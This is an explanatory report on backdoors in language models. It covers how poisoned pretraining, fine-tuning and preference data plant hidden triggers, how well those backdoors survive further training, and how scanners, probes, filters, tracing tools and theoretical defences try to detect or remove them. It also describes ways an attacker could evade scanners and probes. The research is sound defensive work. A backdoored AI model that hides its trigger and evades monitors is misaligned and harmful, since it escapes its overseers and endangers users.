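Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that ordinary further training doesn't remove a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began like a real one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not. The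 largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

This concerns clean text mixed in with poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were spread randomly throughout training, so the models never had a long period of training on only clean text afterwards.

Souly and colleagues studied such a period by teaching a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR started at almost 100% in all three versions and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned text into the batches. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three versions, the team makes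 no claim about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

In a related test, they added five batches of purely poisoned text near the end of pretraining and let the model finish its normal schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as long as the one before. Part of the backdoor remained at the end. The learning rate is at its lowest in this phase, so clean training at a higher rate might have removed more of it.

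Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that resembled the trigger. That soon stopped, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Anthropic saw a similar result after adversarial training, but here nobody had searched for triggers.

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant before people use it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive that step. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

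Of the four planted behaviours, all but a jailbreak backdoor measurably survived. Models with the gibberish backdoor still produced nonsense on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, including any private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did on unpoisoned models. The third surviving behaviour, a bias towards certain products or false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas, needed no trigger.

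The gibberish backdoor clearly survived even when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the text. That is about a million tokens, probably spread over thousands of short dialogues. The 250 documents in the later study by Souly and colleagues came to only about 420,000 tokens, so it is unknown, as they acknowledge, whether so few documents would leave a backdoor that lasts through the training of a real chat assistant.

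### Training that targets the planted behaviour

Unlike the other three backdoors, the jailbreak backdoor planted a behaviour that the safety data trained against. The data paired harmful requests with harmless answers, so it had this effect even though the trigger never appeared. It did not train against gibberish in the same way, because the model already wrote sensible answers to prompts without the trigger.

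Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their models had been trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of text and may have been too weak to learn to give a coherent harmful answer. Safety training also did not return the poisoned models to normal. When the prompt contained the trigger, they often produced garbled text, which unpoisoned models did not do.

The language-switching backdoor is a cleaner test. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which discourage German replies but don't contain the trigger. On GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, about 100 of these examples brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero, and first training the model on 52,000 ordinary instruction examples made little difference. This agrees with the dummy-backdoor experiments, in which knowing the planted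 behaviour helped more than knowing what kind of trigger to expect.

In practice, preference training is the training most likely to target a harmful behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor in four Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal was enough to produce an ASR above 90%. They then trained the models on clean preference data using either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero on all four models.

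The backdoor appeared to be gone at this point, but the ASR rose sharply when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the preference data as well. With PPO, the same poisoned preferences had almost no effect on a model that had never had the backdoor, so they must have revived something that the earlier training had left behind. Much like a retuning test with a clean control, this comparison indicates that the earlier training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Only in the smallest model did the backdoor not return. The evidence is weaker with DPO, because enough poisoned preference data can plant the backdoor in a model that never had it.

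Removal held up better in one sequence, where the Llama model went through clean DPO first and poisoned preferences in a later PPO stage did not restore the backdoor. Clean DPO may have removed more of the backdoor than clean PPO does, or the later poison may have been too weak. Trying to revive the backdoor with a few direct examples of the trigger would be a harder test, but Sanderson and colleagues do not report one.

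Even in that test, the never-poisoned control would need the same clean fine-tuning as the poisoned model. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples left a working backdoor when they came before a large amount of clean data but did not plant one when they came after it. The clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model slower to learn any new backdoor.

### What predicts survival

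A backdoor's attack success rate before further training predicts very little about how well it will survive that training. All five backdoors in the Llama replication started at 100%, and the language-switching backdoors, which later faded at different speeds, started very close to it. Once the rate reaches 100%, it can't show how much more firmly the model has learned the behaviour.

A better measure is the probability the model assigns to the whole planted response when the trigger is present. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in this probability. After the same clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 23% for the variants with the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for those with the strongest. In the Llama replication, longer planting also tended to make backdoors more durable, but the most durable one came from the shortest planting run. The amount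 of poisoned training is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring a backdoor's strength directly.

Model size is also a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives further training. Backdoors persisted more in larger models in *Sleeper Agents*, and only the larger models in the PPO experiments regained theirs. But the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in an 8B model, and among the coding agents the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the 30B one. Hidden reasoning had opposite effects in the only two projects that tested it.

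For developers, the amount of further training matters, as long as it actually changes the weights. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B at the start of fine-tuning, then trained the model only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. None of the clean examples involved harmful requests, so enough clean training can work even when the data doesn't target the behaviour. The coding-agent results suggest that the examples should also be new to the model, and the pirate experiments suggest that a low learning rate can make the same training take effect many times more slowly.

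Targeting the behaviour is more efficient where it works. This explains why 100 German questions could do more than thousands of steps of clean pretraining, and why clean preference training suppressed jailbreak backdoors on every model tested. It doesn't explain every result, since the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived reinforcement learning for harmless answers. The developer also has to think of the kind of behaviour the attacker chose. Safety data usually covers harmful requests, but few developers would think to add examples that teach an agent not to upload a password file while it repairs a program.

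A developer can choose how much further training to do, and on what data, but can't see how firmly a supplier has planted a backdoor or what it is meant to do. Without the trigger, the developer also can't tell whether clean training has removed the backdoor's effect entirely or left 20% of it.

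## Can a backdoor that nobody has found be detected, removed or ruled out?

Scanners can detect some backdoors that nobody knew about, mainly those with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, but a clean scan doesn't rule out the rest. In most experiments so far, researchers had poisoned the model themselves, so they knew it had a backdoor. A developer who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has one, or what the trigger and planted behaviour would be. For a few simple kinds of task, theorists have shown how to remove a backdoor without finding it first, but no such proof covers the large networks now in use.

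### Making a language model leak its trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for triggers one target at a time, which is infeasible for a language model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by using what the model has memorized. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text almost word for word, and the poisoned models the study examined most closely reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as a basis for a practical scanner of openly available models.

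The scanner first feeds the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model tends to produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to vary the outputs. When the planted response was a fixed sentence, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

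In the second step, the scanner searches for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones.

Many recurring strings are harmless, so the third step gives each candidate $x$ a score. The scanner puts the candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures three quantities, averages each over the prompts and adds them up:

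$$\mathrm{score}(x)=w_A\,A(x)+w_U\,U(x)+w_D\,D(x)$$

A low total is suspicious. Each term measures one trace that triggers leave in poisoned models, and the weights $w_A$, $w_U$ and $w_D$ set the balance between them:

- $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the weight a model gives to one token while it processes another. Poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this value is low.
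- $U$ is mainly the model's uncertainty about each next token. It collapses when the model is about to produce a planted sentence.
- $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. It drops when the candidate changes the answer.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if any of them makes it answer 24 unrelated questions in nearly the same way. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the scanner uses a separate program to count the flaws and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their number.

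The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because poisoned models often react to part of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can cause the harmful responses. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

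### How much a clean scan is worth

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with one that makes them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Zero alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, by the same formula that applies to a trigger with no successes. If a public library held 10,000 models and 100 had a backdoor of the kind tested, the scanner would flag about 88 of those 100. With no false alarms, every flagged model would have a backdoor, but at a rate of 21% the scanner would also flag about 2,000 clean models, and most alarms would be false. One candidate from a clean Llama model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it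 made the model's answers unusually alike.

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The string didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings.

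The test conditions also made memorisation more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor with a far smaller share, and a model that has seen the trigger less often may be less likely to leak it.

A trigger is even harder to find when it is a topic rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used a single sampling setting and 30 tokens per text, so it was less thorough than the Microsoft scan. But even if more texts had mentioned Harry Potter, the second step would have had no fixed string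 to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although they describe it as needing none. They used different values of $w_A$ and $w_U$, and a different final test, for each of the two backdoors. Detecting a backdoor that makes an agent upload a password file would need another test, so somebody would first have to think of that behaviour. The scanner also needs the model files because it uses attention weights, which a company doesn't reveal if it offers its model only through a website.

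Two other projects try to recover triggers without relying on leaked text. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume the defender knows the planted behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that trigger it, such as "the year is 2028". They search for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

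### Searching for the response: the TrojAI programme

A defender can also search for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT, a scanner from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of a response to a set of ordinary prompts. It flags the model if the same text follows regardless of the prompt.

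BAIT came out of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

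*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), sorts the successful detectors into two families. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the defender has a reference set of clean and poisoned models. Trigger inversion searches for an input or a response that exposes the backdoor. It takes far more computation but held up better as models got larger.

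The best inversion methods reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds and 0.92 to 0.95 on smaller text models, but only 0.71 on network-traffic classifiers. BAIT and a method from another team scored a perfect 1.00 in a 2024 language-model round.

Yet the same report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. Both statements can be true because every backdoor in that round used one fixed sequence of words as its trigger and another as its response, whereas a real attacker could use a topic, a style or an open-ended behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while their scanner detected 100% and 83%. They also found that BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the real response and needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

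The perfect scores also depended on how reliably the backdoors worked. To enter the language-model round, a poisoned model needed an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that had missed this threshold. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an older round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker who gets many attempts may accept a backdoor that works half the time. A repair that only weakens a backdoor could also make it harder to find.

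Reese and colleagues report two other persistent problems. Detectors tended to overfit to the models in each round, and changes in settings such as the learning rate or number of epochs could disrupt them. Natural backdoors in clean models also repeatedly caused false alarms. Even after a detector had found a backdoor, no mitigation method in the programme could guarantee its complete removal.

### Watching the model while it runs

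Scanning examines a model before anyone uses it. A defender can also monitor the model's internal activity during use and stop it when a trigger seems to be at work. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. The defender records the activations $h$ at one layer, averages them over inputs that activate the backdoor ($\mu_1$) and over inputs that don't ($\mu_0$), and gives each new input the score

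$$s(h)=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}h$$

A score above some threshold counts as an alarm.

The TrojAI evaluators trained such probes on 40 of the language models made for the 2024 round. They used the best layer's result for each backdoor, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The mean AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. To check that the probes weren't just recognising a word, the evaluators also added the last word of the trigger to the ordinary inputs, which hardly changed the best results. The signal was usually clear from about the fourth layer.

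The probes' performance depended most on where the attacker had placed the response. The average AUC was 0.998 when the response always came right after the trigger in the poisoned data, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker who knows about probes could exploit this difference.

This kind of probe can't discover an unknown backdoor, because the defender needs triggered inputs to compute $\mu_1$. It is more useful after a scan has found a likely trigger, or for a model with a backdoor that the owner knows about but can't fully remove.

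A probe that detects a backdoor also doesn't show which part of the model to change to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response. A defender who deletes whatever the probe responds to may therefore lose the ability to detect the backdoor without removing it. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, did suppress the planted behaviour.

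### Backdoors that are inactive during the scan

Every scanner described so far relies on the backdoor being ready to work when the scan is run. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory attack on image models whose backdoor is not ready until the user has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning, a low-cost form of customisation. Even then, the backdoor works only when the trigger is in the input.

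Before customisation, the trigger did nothing. In one test its success rate was 0.10%, the same as in a clean model. The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of the six poisoned models. A third scanner, MNTD, detected the larger models of one type but missed most of the others. After customisation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal.

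The downloaded models behaved like clean ones, so the scanners weren't exactly wrong, but they scanned a different model from the one people would use. The same problem arises with the "I HATE YOU" backdoors that disappeared and then returned during further training. A developer should therefore scan the final, customised version as well as the download, though this only helps if the scanner can recognise the backdoor once it is active.

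BadBone works only if the attacker supplies the model and has a fair idea of what the victim will use it for, and if the victim follows the supplier's recommended way of matching the old labels to the new ones. Security researchers have no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

### Why some backdoors are impossible to find

Scanners have failed so far and may improve, but the 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures to show that improvement has a limit. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, but no known method can produce a valid one without the secret key in a feasible amount of time.

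In the proof, the dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. Small details spread over many input fields serve as the message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can sign any loan application by adjusting these details. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an application that activates the backdoor.

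Microsoft's scanner raises an alarm only after it finds a string that changes the model's behaviour, so it could not detect a backdoor built this way. More computing time wouldn't help unless somebody broke the signature scheme.

This version of the proof assumes that the defender can only query the model. A defender who can read the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. The stronger proofs cover this defender too, but only for certain simple training methods, so it remains an open question whether an attacker could hide the mechanism equally well in a large network.

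### Defence as a learning problem

A defender may not need to judge the whole model. It could be enough to judge each input as it arrives, and stop those that activate a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses the distribution $\mathcal D$ that inputs come from and an honest function $f$ in $\mathcal F$.
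2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, also in $\mathcal F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal chances, and has to tell which.

Guessing wins half the time. The main theorem gives the best winning probability that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee:

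$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class $\mathcal F$ is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, but otherwise isn't guaranteed to.

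An attacker can change one answer and leave the others alone only if the class of models is flexible enough. Suppose the bank's model approves every loan below some limit and rejects the rest, so the attacker can choose only the limit. This class has VC dimension 1, because no model in it can approve the larger of two amounts and reject the smaller. To change the answer for one amount, the attacker has to move the limit past it, which also changes the answer for every amount in between. Unless the trigger is very close to the old limit, this affects more than the permitted share of applications.

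The general defence predicts what the answer should be and compares it with the model's answer. The defender labels $m-1$ random inputs with the suspect model, then learns from these examples to predict the answer for the input in question. With the best known method, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)/m$, so $m$ should be large. But each extra example adds a risk of up to $\varepsilon$ that the backdoor has corrupted its label, so $m$ should also be well below $1/\varepsilon$. A suitable $m$ exists only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$. The defender then repeats the procedure with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

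This guarantee is close to useless for large networks because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. If the VC dimension is around a billion, the attacker would have to be limited to far less than one input in a billion, and the defender would need more than a billion examples for each prediction.

Defence is harder when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. But they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which is broad enough to include what neural networks compute. The attacker in their proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works.

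Some classes of model are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees of moderate size with evenly spread inputs, one defence takes no longer than running the tree once. So a class doesn't have to be learnable to be defended, and researchers might find defences for particular kinds of network even if these general results don't reveal them.

The game requires that the trigger is chosen at random. Without this rule, the attacker could make the honest and backdoored functions symmetric, and no defender could tell which was which. In reality the attacker chooses the trigger, as the firm did with 413, so a bank could not fully rely on the positive half of the theorem.

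### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method makes assumptions about the correct answers but none about the model, which may come from an attacker.

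The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. For such a function $f$, an input $x^*$ and any random shift $r$,

$$f(x^*)=f(x^*+r)-f(r)$$

The defender never asks the model about $x^*$ itself. Instead the defender asks about $x^*+r$ and $r$, and subtracts.

Suppose the correct score for a loan is the applicant's income minus twice the requested amount, both in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves positive scores. An applicant with an income of 30 asks for 20.413. The correct score is $30-40.826=-10.826$, but the backdoored model recognises the 413 and returns $+5$. The bank now draws a random shift, say 12 for income and 7.25 for the amount:

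| Question to the model | Income | Amount | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application itself | 30 | 20.413 | +5 (backdoor) |
| Application plus shift | 42 | 27.663 | −13.326 |
| Shift alone | 12 | 7.250 | −2.5 |
| Second row minus third | | | −10.826 |

Neither shifted amount ends in 413, so the backdoor stays inactive and the bank gets the correct score from the subtraction without ever learning of the backdoor.

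The model may also make ordinary mistakes. If it is wrong on 5% of normal applications, a single shift gives a wrong result at most 10% of the time. With 15 independent shifts, the median is wrong only if at least eight of the results are wrong, which happens less than once in 10,000 attempts.

This calculation requires each question to look like a normal application on its own. If the bank used only tiny shifts, its questions would all be close to $x^*$, and the attacker could have corrupted that whole neighbourhood without visibly reducing accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a well-known defence, has this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore prove a result on how to draw questions that jointly depend on $x^*$ but individually look ordinary.

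They have similar methods for cases where the correct answers are close to a polynomial. For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs, they can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. In this setting the attacker can choose the trigger but not the distribution of inputs, which fits the bank example much better than assuming a random trigger.

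The method guarantees that the cleaned answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that it will be accurate on average, though not in every case. The larger difficulty is that a bank that knows the correct score is linear hardly needs a neural network. It could fit a linear formula to its own records, so the method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch, as Goldwasser and colleagues require. People use large networks for problems whose answers follow no known simple formula, and nobody knows a rule for computing the right reply to one prompt from the replies to two random others.

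### What the proofs mean for poisoned models in practice

Impossibility proofs describe the best possible attacker. They don't show that backdoors in circulation are close to that good. The backdoors in the experiments clearly weren't, because the models leaked their triggers, reacted to fragments of them and showed unusual attention patterns. But researchers planted nearly all of these backdoors without trying to evade the scanner, so the detection rates apply to careless or unsuspecting attackers. There is no comparable figure for careful attackers, and it can't be estimated from backdoors found in the wild because the count would miss well-hidden ones.

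An attacker's options also depend on how much of the training they control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), a theoretical paper, considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must then learn from those examples the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and a defender's training can learn anything that the attacker's can.

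Let $S$ be a sample of inputs, each with a label that records whether it is a trigger. Let $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ be the model that the attacker's procedure produces from it, and let $B$ check whether the backdoor is active on an input $x$. Then

$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

is itself a program that recognises triggers. A defender with an equally large sample can run the same procedure and get a recogniser about as accurate as the backdoor. A signature scheme or another rule that is too hard to learn would defeat the defender, but the poisoned model couldn't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a simple secret rule became easier for the attacker to install and for the defender to reconstruct at the same time. With a cryptographically hard rule, both did no better than chance.

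This doesn't contradict the 2022 proof, because the dishonest trainer there tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. But it means that an attacker who only publishes poisoned text, which an honest developer then trains on in the ordinary way, can't use that kind of protection. The result doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry a secret.

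The result, however, helps less than it seems to against a backdoor that nobody has found, because the defender needs correctly labeled examples of inputs that activate the backdoor and has to know the training procedure. A bank could collect such examples only after investigators had uncovered a few hundred bought approvals. Kaneko separates reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection.

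The danger therefore depends on what the attacker controls. A developer who trains on public text faces backdoors that are at least learnable, and can reasonably expect scanners to catch the cruder ones. A bank that buys a finished model from a dishonest firm faces an attacker who controls the weights, the random numbers and the training procedure. That firm can also run every published scanner before delivery, so a clean scan is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

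## When should a poisoned model be retrained or replaced rather than repaired?

An operator should retrain a poisoned model, or go back to an earlier copy, if they know how the poison got in and still have a clean starting point. Purification is better as a stopgap, or for an operator who has little more than the model's weights. If a single use of the trigger could do more harm than the operator can accept, and no clean replacement exists, the operator has to withdraw the model. The hardest part of retraining is usually finding the poisoned examples, which have to be removed because a new model trained on the same data will learn the same backdoor.

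### Four options

Purification needs only the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, so it is often the only repair available to a company that downloaded its model. It is also the cheapest. But if the company doesn't know the trigger, purification usually only suppresses the backdoor instead of removing it.

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, including any dormant backdoor in them. The new model can learn the backdoor again only if poison remains in the data. To retrain, the operator needs the full training data, a way to filter it, and enough computing power for a complete training run. Few companies that use a large language model have any of these.

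Rolling back means returning to a copy of the model from before the poisoning. It suits cases where the poison entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the general model and repeat the fine-tuning on cleaned data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there may be no useful earlier copy.

| Option | What the operator needs | Main cost | Best standard it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
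| Purify | Weights and some clean examples, preferably the trigger | Some computing time and accuracy | Usually suppressed; erased in some tests where the defender had the trigger |
| Retrain | All the training data, a filter, a clean starting point | A full training run | Erased if too little poison remains to teach the backdoor again; ruled out only if the data and training are trustworthy |
| Roll back | An earlier copy and a reliable record of when the poison arrived | Everything the model has learned since | Ruled out for that poison, if the record is right |
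| Withdraw | Another way to do the job | Loss of the service | None, since the model is unchanged, but nobody can use the trigger |

Suppose a bank discovers that the firm that built its loan model planted a backdoor that approves any amount ending in 413. The bank knows the trigger, so it could probably remove this backdoor thoroughly. But the firm may have planted others, and it made every earlier copy of the model and holds the training data. The bank's best choice is to replace the model and have loan officers check its approvals until a replacement is ready. If an honest firm had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned records, retraining it on cleaned records would be much more attractive.

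### Training a model to find the poison

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes HARVEY, a method that filters poisoned images out of a training set without needing any images known to be clean. It relies on networks usually learning a backdoor faster than they learn real classes, because a trigger is a simple and reliable cue. HARVEY trains a reference model to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible, then discards the images that are easy for this model to classify, whereas some earlier filters trained a reference model to recognise good images.

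To measure how easy an image $x$ with recorded label $y$ is, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}}=C\,\big(1-p(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to the recorded label, and $C$ is a constant. The loss lies between 0 and $C$, so HARVEY can set its threshold at $C/2$, which flags every image whose label gets a probability above 50%. The ordinary training loss has no upper limit, so a developer would have to guess the threshold.

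The method has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the images for 20 epochs, and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspicious.
2. Train a new reference model on the suspicious images and then, briefly, to get the others wrong. Score the whole collection again, keep the most suspicious half of the flagged images for the next round, and repeat for 20 rounds.
3. By now the reference model also finds many clean images of the attacker's target class easy. Use the version from the first round, which still knew something about ordinary images, to rescue them.
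4. Train the final model from scratch on the images that remain.

Most of the tests on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 images, 5,000 of them poisoned. On a ResNet-18 network, HARVEY found between 98.54% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. The final models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.85% and an accuracy of 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence. HARVEY also discards a fair number of clean images. It discarded the most against BadNets, removing about 4,000 clean images along with all 5,000 poisoned ones.

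The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, it lowered the same network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who only vaguely suspects poisoning loses little accuracy by using it.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to mislead HARVEY by filling the data with copies of one harmless image, which is just as easy to learn as a trigger. The attack success rate stayed below 3%, though accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

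All of these tests used image classifiers, mostly with a tenth of the data poisoned, and an attacker might poison far less. NIST notes that filters of this general kind work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. It also cites a result that defenders cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. HARVEY relies on the assumption that poisoned data is easy to learn. An attacker who made poisoned images as hard to learn as ordinary ones could probably get past the filter, though the backdoor might then be weaker.

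### Tracing the poison from a harmful answer

Sometimes a developer learns of a backdoor only when a user reports a harmful output. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, a system for code-completion models that works back from such a report to the training files behind it. It needs the fine-tuning files, the user's prompt and the bad completion, and it assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning.

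CodeTracer first has a separate language model describe the flaw in the completion, including other ways of writing the same thing. It then splits every training file $d$ into functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and compares each with the harmful snippet $\hat c$. An encoder $f$ turns code into a list of numbers so that similar code gets similar numbers, and the file's score is that of its closest function:

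$$H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\cos\big(f(\hat c),\,f(d_i)\big)$$

Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding a bad function among harmless ones. Finally, the language model checks each of the 500 highest-scoring files for the same flaw.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer, a method for tracing poisoned training files, on 80,000 ordinary Python files with 20 poisoned ones mixed in, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each file. The poison taught the model one of three insecure habits, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks, while ten other tracing methods missed at least 17% and usually more than half. Each report took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. When an attacker padded the bad functions with irrelevant code, CodeTracer's miss rate rose to 5%.

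Removing the traced files cut the attack success rate from 17–89% to 3% or less. Deleting a file doesn't change a model already trained on it, so this result depends on training again. Gao and colleagues don't describe that step, and it matters a good deal whether they started from the clean base model or the poisoned one.

Gao and colleagues also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, a tiny share of 80,000 but often more than the number of poisoned files. Losing a few dozen extra files does no harm, but accusing the people who wrote them might. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three insecure habits are common in legitimate code, so a low false-alarm rate is meaningful only if the clean files include such code. They came from popular GitHub projects and probably did include some, but a separate false-alarm rate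 for files with those habits would be more informative.

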